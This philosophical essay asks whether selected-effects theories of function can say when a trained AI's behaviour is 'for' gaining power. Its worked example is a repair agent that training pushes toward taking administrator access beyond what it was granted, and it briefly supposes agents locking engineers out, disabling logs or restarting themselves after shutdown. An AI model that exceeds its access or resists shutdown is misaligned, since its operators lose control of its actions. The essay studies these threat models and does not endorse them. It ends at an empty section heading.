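# Selected-effects accounts of function and power-seeking in trained AI

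## The question and the terms it needs

In writing on AI safety, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps resources, access or influence, usually beyond what its designers intended. The worry about it rests mostly on the claim that more power tends to help an agent, whatever its goals. But AI systems get much of their behaviour from training, which strengthens whatever earned reward, and a system might come out of training with a habit of acquiring power that nobody planned and that doesn't come from any desire for power. Philosophers of biology face a similar puzzle with hearts, which are for pumping blood although nobody intended them to be. On an etiological account of function, hearts are for pumping because pumping helped cause hearts to be reproduced over generations, and so explains why there are hearts now. An effect with that kind of history is called a selected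 effect. One can reason in the same way about a trained AI system and ask whether some of its behaviour is for gaining power.

Suppose a company trains a software-repair agent, a program that receives a fault report and tries to fix the fault on one of the company's machines. At the start of each attempt, the agent can either obtain administrator access, which would let it change anything on the machine (action A), or use only the access the company gave it (action B). It fixes the fault in 90% of attempts after A and in 50% after B. A fix earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The agent chooses A 10% of the time before training and almost always by the end. Suppose also that the trained agent has no explicit representation of power as a goal, meaning that no internal state both represents having power or wider access and steers the agent towards actions that lead to it. In what sense,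 if any, does this agent seek power?

### What training does to the agent

An episode is one complete attempt, from fault report to fix or failure. The reward is the number that the training process assigns to the result. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. This rule is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and initially gives A a probability of 0.1. Reinforcement is a training update that makes a behaviour more probable because reward followed it. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion piece to a scenario of fast AI progress, describes the same cycle, in which the system attempts a task, the training process scores the attempt, and reinforcement pushes the system towards higher scores.

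In the first 1,000 episodes, the agent picks A about 100 times and earns about 90 rewards, and it picks B about 900 times and earns about 450. Most of the early rewards follow B, but B still becomes less likely because what matters is the reward per use. A common type of update raises the probability of actions that beat the average reward and lowers the probability of the rest. The average over all 1,000 episodes is 0.54, which A beats by 0.36 and B misses by 0.04. As A becomes more frequent, the average climbs towards 0.9, and B falls further below it. The reward depends only on the fix, not on administrator access.

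Something like this has happened in real training. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, discusses an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded for handling objects, yet both learned strategies that depended on controlling them, and the hiders even locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith notes that it isn't clear how much planning to ascribe to these agents, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage this behavior. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same experiment, along with an imagined AI that manages a supply chain, to argue that a system need not "want" power in a human sense to behave this way. That may well be right, but it leaves open what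 "seeking" means in such cases.

### Two senses of power

In formal work, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as Alexander Turner and colleagues define it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are out of reach. Roughly, an agent's power is how well it could do from its current position, averaged over a large spread of possible goals. Suppose ten jobs might come up on the company's machine, and that ordinary access suffices for three of them and administrator access for eight (these figures are invented too). An agent with ordinary access scores 0.3, and one with administrator access scores 0.8. These scores are separate from the 50% and 90% in the example, which measure success at the one task the company set, and an action can raise one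 kind of figure without raising the other.

The other sense is power over people. Carlsmith's argument about existential risk ends with humans permanently disempowered, and he is alarmed by systems that seek power over humans because they could lead there. The two senses overlap but are not the same. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats staying in existence, resources, information and better cognition as ways for an agent to have more power to achieve its goals, and none of these has to leave anyone else worse off. It is easy to confuse the general sense with the alarming one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that several of the best-known formal results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and do not establish that agents will pursue power itself, let alone to a catastrophic degree.

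Power in the general sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, for example through resources, access or influence. Administrator access is plainly power in this sense. It may also be power over people, depending on details such as whether the agent could lock the engineers out or switch off the logs they rely on. The example uses the general sense, which does not imply harm.

### Carlsmith's definition

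Most later discussion starts from Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He worries about misaligned power-seeking, by which he means "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways that the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

The phrase about gaining and maintaining power describes a kind of effect, but the effect need not occur. An attempt to break into a server counts even if it fails. The clause about intention refers to the designers' intentions, not the system's. The last clause requires the behaviour to come from the system's objectives rather than from a mere lack of skill, and "active efforts" suggests the same. Carlsmith gives the contrasting example of nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and prone to spread but isn't trying to do either. In a footnote he allows that pathogens and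 computer viruses are a closer analogy, but he sets them aside too because they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. A pathogen spreads well because its ancestors spread and left descendants. This is a clear case of a selected-effects explanation, and Carlsmith does not think it is enough for power-seeking.

Carlsmith is concerned with agentic planners, systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives on the basis of models of the world. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to planning for that description to predict its behaviour, even if it does not explicitly represent an objective function. The repair agent may therefore well qualify without such a representation if it weighs up routes to a fix and takes the one through administrator access, but not if the fault report simply triggers A, much as a hot stove triggers the withdrawal of a hand. Carlsmith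 concedes that he has no rigorous account of when unintended behaviour is due to a system's objectives and when it is due to something else, and the repair agent is a case that needs such an account.

Researchers who borrow the definition sometimes narrow it. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the first half almost unchanged but say that power-seeking arises as an instrumental sub-goal, which the system adopts to do better at its assigned objective. Under that wording, the repair agent does not count as power-seeking, however it behaves, because by stipulation it has no such sub-goal.

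### The causal definition and accidents

Two simpler definitions separate Carlsmith's ingredients. Under a causal definition, behaviour is power-seeking if it leads to a gain in power, whatever happens inside the system. Turner and colleagues use a definition of this kind, in which an action "seeks power" if it leads to states where the agent has more power. By this definition A seeks power, and it did so just as much on the first day of training, when the agent had learned nothing, as on the last.

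Because the definition is so simple, an observer can apply it from outside, given a measure of power, and mathematicians can prove things with it. It also doesn't make optimal behaviour power-seeking by definition. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another but is no more likely to be the best choice for a randomly drawn goal.

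The standard complaint about the causal definition is that it counts accidents. Suppose the repair agent chooses B, and a bug in an installer leaves it logged in as administrator. It never uses the access and fixes the fault as it would have anyway. It has gained power through its own action, so the definition groups this episode with those in which it chose A. Requiring the gain to be regular does not help much, because the bug could occur every time and the agent might still never use the access.

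How serious this complaint is depends on what the definition is used for. Turner and colleagues wanted to know which actions are best for most reward functions, and for that purpose, how an agent came to take those actions doesn't matter. The complaint matters when someone infers what a system is trying to do from the fact that its action leads to more power.

### The motivational definition and inner states

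A motivational definition counts behaviour as power-seeking only if the system is moved by a goal of having power. The goal can be final, where the system values power for its own sake, or instrumental, where it values power as a means to something else. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* contains a clear test of this type for the extreme case. A system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. Any such test rightly excludes the installer bug.

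Most of the literature is about instrumental goals, but training could also produce final goals. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes how power might start out useful to a system and how reinforcement might then lead the system to value it for its own sake. He calls this a real possibility but sets it aside, saying that it needs specific hypotheses about which motivations training instils.

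The standard complaint against the motivational definition is that those hypotheses are hard to test. Suppose a repair agent chooses A nearly every time, and we no longer stipulate what is inside it. It may want the access in order to fix the fault. It may have come to value access as such, or it may care only about a high score and have found that A delivers one. Or it may have a fixed habit of issuing a certain command whenever a fault report arrives, with no outcome in view. All of these agents would produce the same training record. The *AI Goals Forecast* faces the same problem on a larger scale. It treats a goal of scoring well and a goal such as power or resources, which merely went along with scoring well, as rival guesses about what one course of training would leave behind.

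Looking inside the system can only partly remedy this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), otherwise a sceptic about arguments for AI catastrophe, grants that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, both because current systems remain difficult to interpret and because a system with such goals could have reason to hide them. Thorstad (2024) also distinguishes what training rewards a system for from what the system internally optimises, and notes that not everyone agrees that a trained system will internally optimise anything.

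In practice, researchers infer the motive from the behaviour. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, labels an action as power-seeking if it is "primarily aimed at" more control, influence or surplus resources than short-term survival requires, and as self-preservation if its main goal is to avoid imminent harm. An attack on another agent can fall under either label, depending on the attacker's circumstances. In the paper's examples, it is power-seeking if the attacker already has plenty, and self-preservation if the attack is for the bare minimum needed to survive. This is a sensible way to code actions, but it replaces the aim in the definition with a judgement about the situation. Huang and colleagues also assess misaligned motives through observable behaviour.

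Conversely, the motivational definition may leave out too much. An agent that acquires administrator access by habit still has that access. Carlsmith himself sketches, in a footnote, a way to predict power-seeking without mentioning goals. Suppose a system's behaviour promotes some outcome across many complex circumstances. If we should expect that behaviour to carry over to a new circumstance, and power would promote the outcome there, then we should expect the system to seek power there. He points out that the argument depends heavily on the expectation that the behaviour will carry over, and he thinks it is strongest when it relies on an expectation that something like planning will develop.

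### The etiological proposal

The etiological proposal instead uses a behaviour's history: a trained behaviour counts as power-seeking if earlier instances of it brought gains in power, and those gains helped cause training to strengthen or retain it. Philosophers have applied selected effects to agency, representation and deception in AI systems, but no published paper appears to develop the idea for power-seeking. This formulation is therefore inferred from these philosophers' accounts of function, and Carlsmith, Turner and Tarsney are not committed to it.

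To be a middle ground, the proposal would have to keep the strengths of the other two definitions. It should exclude the installer bug, and it appears to, because access that goes unused contributes nothing to reward and so nothing to reinforcement. It should include the repair agent's choice of A, whether or not the agent has a goal. It should also rest on evidence that people can obtain, such as records of what the agent did in training and what reward followed. Otherwise it loses its advantage over the motivational definition.

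Two further demands look harder to meet. The first is to explain why power is the right description of what made the difference in training. Training strengthened A because A led to fixes by way of one particular kind of access on one particular kind of machine, and "administrator access" or "opening locked files" fits that history too. The second is to show that the agent seeks power. On any theory of function, a function belongs primarily to a piece of behaviour, whereas a goal belongs to a whole system. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but isn't trying to pump it. Showing that A has the function of gaining power therefore does not yet show that the agent seeks power.

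## Choosing a theory of function

Whether taking administrator access can have the function of gaining power depends on what a function is, and philosophers disagree about that even for hearts. They largely agree, though, on what a theory of function must account for. A heart pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds, but only pumping is its function. A damaged heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is why doctors call it defective. And the claim that hearts are for pumping seems to explain why animals have hearts.

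A theory should therefore separate functions from accidents, allow for malfunction, and explain why the trait is there. Malfunction and explaining a trait by its function both seem mysterious in biology. Garson points out in *Function and Teleology* that a camera malfunctions when it can't do what its manufacturer made it for, but a kidney has no manufacturer. A kidney must also exist before it can filter blood, so filtering seems to come too late to explain why the kidney is there.

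The same requirements apply to the repair agent. Taking administrator access (action A) lets it into protected files, which helps with many fixes. Suppose that A also adds a line to the machine's log, which doesn't help with any fix, and that A sometimes fails because the server that grants permissions is down. A theory suits this case if it distinguishes gaining access from adding the log line, counts A as failing at something when the server is down, and helps explain why A rose from 10% of the agent's choices to nearly all of them.

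### Wright's formula and Boorse's hose

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the etiological approach its best-known early form. He proposed that the function of X is Z when two conditions hold: X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The causation is cyclical but runs forwards in time, since earlier pumping leads to later hearts, which pump in turn. Hearts produce sounds too, but they are not there because they do, so making sounds is not their function. Wright meant the formula to cover artifacts as well. In an example of Garson's, a manufacturer puts wipers on a windscreen because they can clear water from it.

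The agent's access-taking also passes. A is frequent now because it gave access in earlier episodes, and A produces access. A also produces the log line, which did not help make A frequent.

The formula is less clear about malfunction, because its first condition mentions what X does, and a ruined heart doesn't pump. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, takes etiological theorists to agree, with the possible exception of Wright, that a thing can have a function it never performs.

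Christopher Boorse raised a more damaging problem in 1976. In his example, a laboratory hose leaks a noxious gas that knocks out every scientist who tries to seal the leak. The leak is there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a result of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions therefore hold, even though the leak has no function.

A software bug can behave like such a leak. Suppose a faulty script on one of the company's machines crashes the administration console whenever an engineer opens the console to delete the script. The script is still there because it keeps engineers out, so by Wright's formula keeping engineers out is its function. A definition of power-seeking based on that formula would have to count this bug as power-seeking.

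### Selected effects

In the 1980s Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects theory, which rules out the hose example by requiring selection. On this theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if and only if earlier instances of the trait produced that effect, selection favoured the trait over alternatives because of that effect, and this helps explain why the trait is there now.

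The leak never outcompeted other leaks that were worse at knocking people out, and the script had no competitors either. Hearts did compete, in the sense that animals whose hearts pumped better tended to leave more descendants. Garson says some version of this theory is probably the most widely held among philosophers.

This theory easily explains malfunction, because a trait's function depends on what earlier instances did. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although most never do. Likewise, an attempt at A on a dead server has the function of gaining access even though it fails to.

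A standard objection to the selected-effects theory is that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan answers that she is defining functions themselves, as chemists define water as H2O, and not reporting what people mean by the word. Like Harvey, an engineer might work out what A is for by watching the agent, without opening the training logs. On the selected-effects theory, she would still be right because of the training history.

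New traits are a harder case for the selected-effects theory. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini describe a bacterium with a mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The mutation helps at once, but on this theory it has no function until selection has acted on it. Similarly, the repair agent's first use of A has no function, even though it may give access and lead to a fix. This result is odd for a biologist who wants to know what helps the bacterium, but reasonable for someone asking what training has put into a system, because training had put in nothing when the agent first used A.

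### Recent selection, retention and learning

Ostriches have wings partly because wings helped their distant ancestors to fly, but ostrich wings are no longer for flying. In 1994 Peter Godfrey-Smith dealt with such cases by restricting functions to the effects that explain a trait's recent maintenance under selection. Paul Griffiths had proposed in 1992 that the relevant period must be long enough that biologists would expect the trait to shrink if it contributed nothing to fitness.

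Capraru doubts that the restriction explains anything. Ancestral flight is still one of the causes of today's ostrich wings, however narrow a period the theorist picks. Capraru argues that nobody has shown how an etiological theory can ignore that cause.

Griffiths's measure can also be applied to training. Suppose the company moves every file that the agent needs out of the protected area, so that B now works as well as A, and then trains the agent further. Whether A keeps its function depends on whether the new training would wear down a useless habit. If every extra command slightly reduces the reward and the agent still tries B now and then, A starts to decline, and what remains of it is a vestige, like the ostrich's wing. If nothing in the new training works against A, the relevant period reaches back to the time when access increased the reward, and A keeps its old function. A model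 whose weights no longer change can't lose a function this way.

A larger obstacle is that the original theory concerned traits that organisms pass on to offspring, and the repair agent has none. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, trace several attempts to widen the theory. Godfrey-Smith suggested that behaviour learned by trial and error can have functions, because reinforcement preserves some behaviours and the others die out. Garson developed the most general version in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2017), which defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction, or merely to its differential retention, within a population.

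A young brain forms more connections between nerve cells than it will keep. The connections compete, and those whose cells tend to fire together survive. The surviving connections were retained because of what they did, even though connections don't reproduce. The repair agent's access-taking looks similar, since training kept and strengthened it because of the fixes it led to.

If retention is enough for a function, however, a theorist has to be strict about requiring competition. Garson's survey distinguishes a strong etiological theory, which requires selection among variants, from a weak one, which requires only that a trait's effect helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Suppose the company trains a single agent that takes A from the first episode and never tries anything else. The average reward is then 0.9 from the start, and A does no better or worse than that, so on average the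 updates neither strengthen nor weaken A. Suppose also that the company would have scrapped any agent that fixed fewer than 80% of faults. This agent is still in use partly because A gives it access, even though A was never selected over an alternative.

Under a weak theory of retention, A would have a function here, but so would Boorse's leak, which persists because of what it does. Weak theories in biology exclude the leak by giving functions only to heritable traits, but a theory of retention drops that restriction. An etiological theory for trained systems therefore seems to need the strong form, which requires that the behaviour prevailed over alternatives.

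Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) applies more directly to learned behaviour. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the approach as disjunctive in effect, meaning that a function can come from selection or from another historical process that stabilised the trait, such as learning from feedback. A would then have a function because feedback stabilised it, whether or not a weight update counts as selection. But Shea needs a reason to include learning and exclude the hose. Garson's single condition provides one, if training meets it.

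### Rivals that ignore history

On Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, and the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. The function doesn't have to explain why the part is there. The heart's function is to pump when the investigator wants to know how blood circulates. The best argument for this view is that it fits much scientific practice. Anatomists and physiologists usually study what an organ does now, and they can explain how it works without knowing how it evolved. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) takes a related approach to neural networks, recommending that researchers break a model into components and find out what each contributes to the capacities of the whole.

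Cummins's account has trouble separating functions from accidental effects. Neurons produce heat as well as electrical signals, and Dong and Piccinini object that the account counts both as functions. In the repair agent, A has the function of giving access if we are explaining how the agent fixes faults, but the log line has a function instead if we are explaining how the company's auditors can reconstruct what the agent did. A also had its function on the first day, since it contributed to fixes then too.

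Garson defends Cummins against the charge that his account assigns too many functions. Cummins was describing a style of explanation, and an explanation of how an appendix causes appendicitis is a good one. The defence succeeds, but it also shows why the account can't settle what training made A for. Malfunction is now less of a problem for the account. Dong and Piccinini report Brandon Conley's (2023) proposal that an item malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar items play in similar systems. The attempt on the dead server would then be a malfunction, because other attempts at A do give access.

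Goal-contribution accounts define a part's function as its contribution to a goal of the system. In older versions, a system is goal-directed if it reaches or keeps some state from many starting points and corrects for disturbances. For example, the muscles release water into the blood when it holds too little, and the kidneys remove water when it holds too much. One difficulty is that a ball in a bowl also comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points. Another is that a system can have a goal and never reach it, so reaching a state can't be what makes that state a goal.

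Dong and Piccinini favour a newer version, on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to its helping others. A headache that sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys the office has saved a life, but headaches don't regularly do this, so saving lives isn't their function. The account's strongest point is that it gives the bacterium's new mutation a function at once. It also counts a heart as malfunctioning if it pumps too slowly for the situation.

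The repair agent has none of those biological goals, so the account needs a goal from elsewhere. Fixing faults is the obvious candidate, if the agent gets around obstacles to reach a fix. A would then have the function of gaining access, because access regularly contributes to fixes. But the account requires knowing the agent's goals before assigning any functions, so those functions can't be used to find out whether the agent has goals.

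Capraru tries to gain the advantages of appealing to goals while keeping an etiological theory. A trait's history has to place it under a norm of producing a certain effect and thereby helping its "originators" towards states that they actively adjust to reach. The originators need not aim at these states consciously. A homing pigeon, for example, adjusts in this way when it corrects its course after being blown off it. The originators of a heart are organisms, and those of an artifact are often the people who made it. For the repair agent, they might be the engineers or perhaps the training process, which adjusts the weights towards higher reward. Both were working towards getting machines repaired, so A may well meet Capraru's condition in either case. But if the engineers were also trying to limit the agent's access, A helped them towards one of the states they sought and away from another.

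On organisational accounts, a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the organism that maintains it. The heart circulates the oxygen and nutrients that sustain the body, which in turn sustains the heart. Heart sounds contribute nothing to this maintenance, so they have no function. A part malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution. These accounts are attractive because they base this standard on the organism as it is now, not on its ancestry or an investigator's interests.

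Sperm and eggs are a problem for these accounts because they help produce the next generation, not maintain the body that contains them. Capraru adds the case of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the behaviour of the mice it infects. If it does so because the change helps the parasite spread, then spreading the parasite is the change's function, even though the change helps neither the mouse nor that particular pairing of mouse and parasite to survive.

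The repair agent hardly maintains itself. The company stores its weights, pays for the electricity and restarts it after a crash. A contributes to none of this, so it has no function on an organisational account. A would have a function in an agent that used administrator access to restart itself after engineers had shut it down, because access would help keep that agent running and the running agent would keep taking access. The account may be a good way to identify this alarming kind of power acquisition, but it misses the more ordinary kind in the example.

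García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to the selected-effects theory itself. Some of their objections apply only to a "bare" version, under which a trait has a function if it reproduces earlier items that had the same effects. Hearts inherit their red colour as reliably as their pumping, so the bare version can't explain why only the pumping is a function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon accept that versions requiring selection *for* an effect need separate treatment, and the definition given above is one of those versions.

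Their other objections apply to every version of the theory. Natural selection, they argue, is like a sieve that lets some traits through and holds others back. It doesn't pump blood, and hearts must already pump blood before selection can retain them. They also object that the theory leads to a regress, because it explains a heart's function by the success of earlier hearts, whose functions depend on still earlier ones. They propose basing function instead on the physical work an organism does from moment to moment to counter its tendency to decay. On their account, for example, the function of heat production in a mammal is to replace the heat the body loses.

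The regress looks avoidable. A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what they were for, so the first structure that pumped could have done so without having a function. The same goes for the agent's first use of A. A selected-effects theorist can also accept the point about work, since a theory can explain why hearts are there without explaining how they pump.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon's better argument is that a trait passes through selection because it already benefits the organism, so the benefit, rather than selection, gives the trait its function. In the repair agent, it is hard to say what benefits from A. Reward isn't obviously good for the agent the way oxygen is good for an animal. Someone who thinks functions require a beneficiary should doubt that training gives behaviour any functions, unless the beneficiaries are people.

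### Functions that people give

Artifacts seem to get their functions from people. A screwdriver is for driving screws, even if its owner mostly uses it to open paint cans. *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* distinguishes three approaches, which identify an artifact's function with the purpose for which agents make or select it, the capacity for which people keep reproducing it, or its role in Cummins's sense. It cites Neander for the first approach and Millikan for the second, so the two founders of the selected-effects theory took different approaches to artifacts.

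The case for intentions is strongest with inventions, because a new gadget has a function on the day its inventor finishes it, despite having no history of selection. Some philosophers reply that a sort of selection took place in the inventor's head, because designers imagine variants and build the best one. Others deny that artifacts and organs have functions in the same sense. Neither reply quite covers the repair agent. The company certainly made it for a purpose, but the choice of A over B happened during training, not in a designer's head.

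Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) addresses this gap between a system's purpose and its inner workings. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. For example, some group of weights may cause the repair agent to request wider access when a command is refused. If no engineer knows about that group, it is hard to see how anyone could have intended it to have that effect.

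The conference paper answers that people's intentions can give a component a function indirectly, through the function of the whole system. The system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

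The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of this mechanism. But they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals contributed to that by forming the plates, so forming the plates was the minerals' function. Similarly, a component of a neural network can have a function that its engineers have never heard of, and nobody has to consult the training history to find it.

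This resembles Cummins's account, except that function depends on people's purposes rather than the investigator's curiosity. If a company deploys a system to do something, the system ought to do it, and a component that stops making its usual contribution has malfunctioned. On Cummins's account, the component has only begun to play a different role. The paper is about what the internal states of AI models represent, not about power, so what it implies for the repair agent has to be inferred.

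Whether gaining access is a deployment function of A depends on how one words the company's purpose. If the company deployed the agent to fix faults by whatever means work, then A contributes to that purpose much as the minerals contribute to durable concrete, and gaining access is a deployment function of A even if nobody at the company knows that A happens. If the company deployed the agent to fix faults *with the access it was given*, A has no such function, and the agent departs from its purpose every time it takes A.

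Companies seldom write down every means they would object to, so the account needs a rule for how many of their unstated wishes are part of the purpose. The Roman concrete example doesn't supply one, because the Romans had no reason to object to the minerals. The account must also handle functions that come from using a system as well as from designing it. An intruder who takes over the agent to break into protected machines gives it the deployment function of breaking in, and the agent then has two conflicting functions.

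### How the verdict reverses

Suppose the company's purpose does include the limit on access. When the trained agent takes administrator access, A does what training strengthened it for doing, so on the selected-effects theory A performs its function. On the deployment account the same action is a failure, because the company deployed the agent to work without that access.

The verdicts are reversed if the company installs a security check that blocks A, and the agent falls back on ordinary access and fixes the fault. A, one of the agent's best-established behaviours, then fails to perform its selected function, but the agent does what the company deployed it to do. An engineer who says that the agent is "working properly" after the change is using the company's standard rather than the one set by training.

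These verdicts don't contradict each other, since they apply different standards to the same episode. Similarly, if the change in the infected mouse's behaviour spreads the parasite, the change does what selection favoured it for, even though it may be very bad for the mouse. Both can be true because the change is a product of the parasite's evolutionary history and serves the parasite's interests.

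But the reversal does make words like "malfunction" risky in discussions of power-seeking. Calling access-taking a malfunction suggests that something broke, and people who look for the broken part may find nothing, because training ran as its designers set it up. Saying that A "performs its function", however, can sound like approval, which the selected-effects theory does not imply.

The reversal also does not occur if the company is content with any means of fixing faults, because A then performs its function on both accounts. A verdict of failure under the deployment account therefore requires evidence about what people wanted from the system, while a verdict under the selected-effects theory requires evidence about what happened in training.

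### Matching the theory to the purpose

Cummins's account suits a researcher who wants to know how a finished model works. She can use it to trace how the agent gets from a fault report to a fix, and what wider access adds, without first settling why the agent behaves this way.

Deployment functions suit questions about whether a product does what people made or bought it for. The conference paper goes further, arguing that researchers who study the insides of AI models want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use those models for, so training history is mostly irrelevant. That seems right for a component that helps with the intended task.

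The argument is weaker for behaviour that nobody wanted. Where the company forbids administrator access, the deployment account classifies A as a failure, but it can't explain why the agent fails in this way rather than by fixing fewer faults or crashing more machines. The training history explains this, because access led to fixes more often than the alternative did. It also suggests fixing the problem by changing what earns reward or making ordinary access work better.

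Goal-contribution accounts become useful once there is independent evidence of a system's goals, and organisational accounts would be useful for a system that used its access to keep itself running. Neither helps much with a habit that training may have left in an agent that has no such goal and does nothing to keep itself running.

The selected-effects theory best fits the question of whether training made a behaviour *for* gaining power, because that question is about the behaviour's history. The version used must allow a behaviour to acquire a function by being retained, even if it has no offspring. It must also require that the behaviour was retained over real alternatives, and base the function on the most recent period in which a useless behaviour would have declined. This approach assumes that training is a kind of selection or at least, as on Shea's view, a kind of learning that can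 also give behaviours functions.

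## Checking that training counts as selection

Under the selected-effects theory, the repair agent's access-taking has a function only if it prevailed over alternatives because of something it did. Training would therefore have to favour some behaviours over others because of their effects. The description "reward makes behaviour more likely" is too loose to settle whether training does this. Working through one update in numbers gives a more exact description to compare with natural selection.

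### One update in numbers

Let p be the probability that the agent takes administrator access (action A) rather than using only ordinary access (action B). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so suppose that training instead adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. When p is 0.1, z is about −2.20. In a real network, z would depend on a vast number of weights, but here training adjusts it directly.

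In a policy-gradient method, a common kind of reinforcement learning, training shifts z after each action to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward. A reward of 1 pushes z up by 1 − p after A (0.9 at the start) and down by p after B (0.1 at the start). The agent takes A in 10% of attempts and succeeds in 90% of those, so A contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 to the expected push, or expected gradient. It takes B in the other 90% and succeeds in half of those, so B contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045 in the other direction. The expected push is therefore 0.081 − 0.045 = 0.036 at the start, and p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.5) in general.

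The training process multiplies the gradient by a step size. A step size of 10, which is large enough to make the change easy to see, raises z by 0.36 to about −1.84 and p from 0.1 to about 0.137.

The last bracket in the formula is the difference between the two success rates, so training doesn't favor A on average if B succeeds just as often. Suppose the company unlocks the protected files and B also fixes 90% of faults. The bracket is then 0.9 − 0.9, and the expected gradient is zero. Single attempts still move z up or down, because chance decides which action the agent tries and whether a fix follows. Over many updates, p could change a lot, much as a harmless mutation can spread through a small population by luck. A habit of taking access that arose this way would have no selected function, even if it became strong.

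### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists use a very similar formula. The replicator equation describes how the shares of different types in a population change when some types are fitter than others. For a population of finches in which a share p have long beaks and the rest have short ones, it reads:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (fitness of long beaks − fitness of short beaks)

With success rates in place of fitness, the right-hand side is the expected gradient from the repair agent's update. The match isn't yet exact, because the gradient gives the rate at which z changes and the replicator equation gives the rate at which p changes. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so under the ordinary policy gradient, p changes at a rate of 0.4[p(1 − p)]².

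The match becomes exact under the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the agent's probabilities rather than by how much it changes z. This cancels one factor of p(1 − p), so the log-odds rise at a constant rate of 0.4 and p follows the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for any number of actions, the mismatch comes from an extra probability factor in the ordinary gradient. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) describes the natural update as multiplying each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a step of 1, each update multiplies the repair agent's odds of choosing A by about 1.49, just as the ratio of a faster-growing strain of bacteria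 to a slower one is multiplied by a fixed factor in each generation.

The extra factor in the ordinary gradient mostly affects speed. Raising how often the repair agent takes A from 10% to 90% requires 11 units of training time under the natural gradient and about 66 under the ordinary one. Raising it from 1% to 10% requires 6 units under the natural gradient and about 237 under the ordinary one.

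Hennes and colleagues regard this slowness as a defect and illustrate it with a coin-matching game. The learner wins a round by making the same choice as an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A learner using the ordinary gradient adapted slowly to the switch, and its score fell further behind that of the best fixed choice in longer games. A learner using Hedge, a step-by-step relative of the replicator equation, fell behind by nearly the same amount regardless of the game's length.

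Because of the same slowness, a trained behaviour also takes longer to lose its function. On the version of the theory adopted earlier, a behaviour keeps its function until selection has had time to weaken a useless habit. If the agent takes A 99.9% of the time and the company then makes A useless and slightly worse than B, the ordinary gradient will take a very long time to bring B back. The period that determines A's function therefore goes back further than it would under the natural gradient.

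The ordinary gradient also departs from the replicator equation when several options are equally good. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes it as a "warped" version of the equation, in which training still concentrates on the best options but does not preserve the ratios among them. Suppose the repair agent has two equally effective commands for obtaining administrator access and initially uses one 8% of the time and the other 2%. Under the replicator equation, both displace B and the ratio between them stays at four to one. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio grows. Both commands still displace B because of their success, but the more common one gains on the other only because it was used more at the start, so that gain can't give it a function of its own.

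The match with the replicator equation shows that, in this simple case, training changes the agent's behaviour as selection changes a population. Alternatives have to exist, since the gradient is zero when p is 0 or 1, and the more successful alternative spreads at the other's expense. The match doesn't show which effect of A made it more successful. The figure of 0.4 would be the same whether A worked by opening locked files or by restarting a jammed service. The equation also describes one isolated choice, whereas a large network makes all its choices with the same weights.

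### Differences from natural selection

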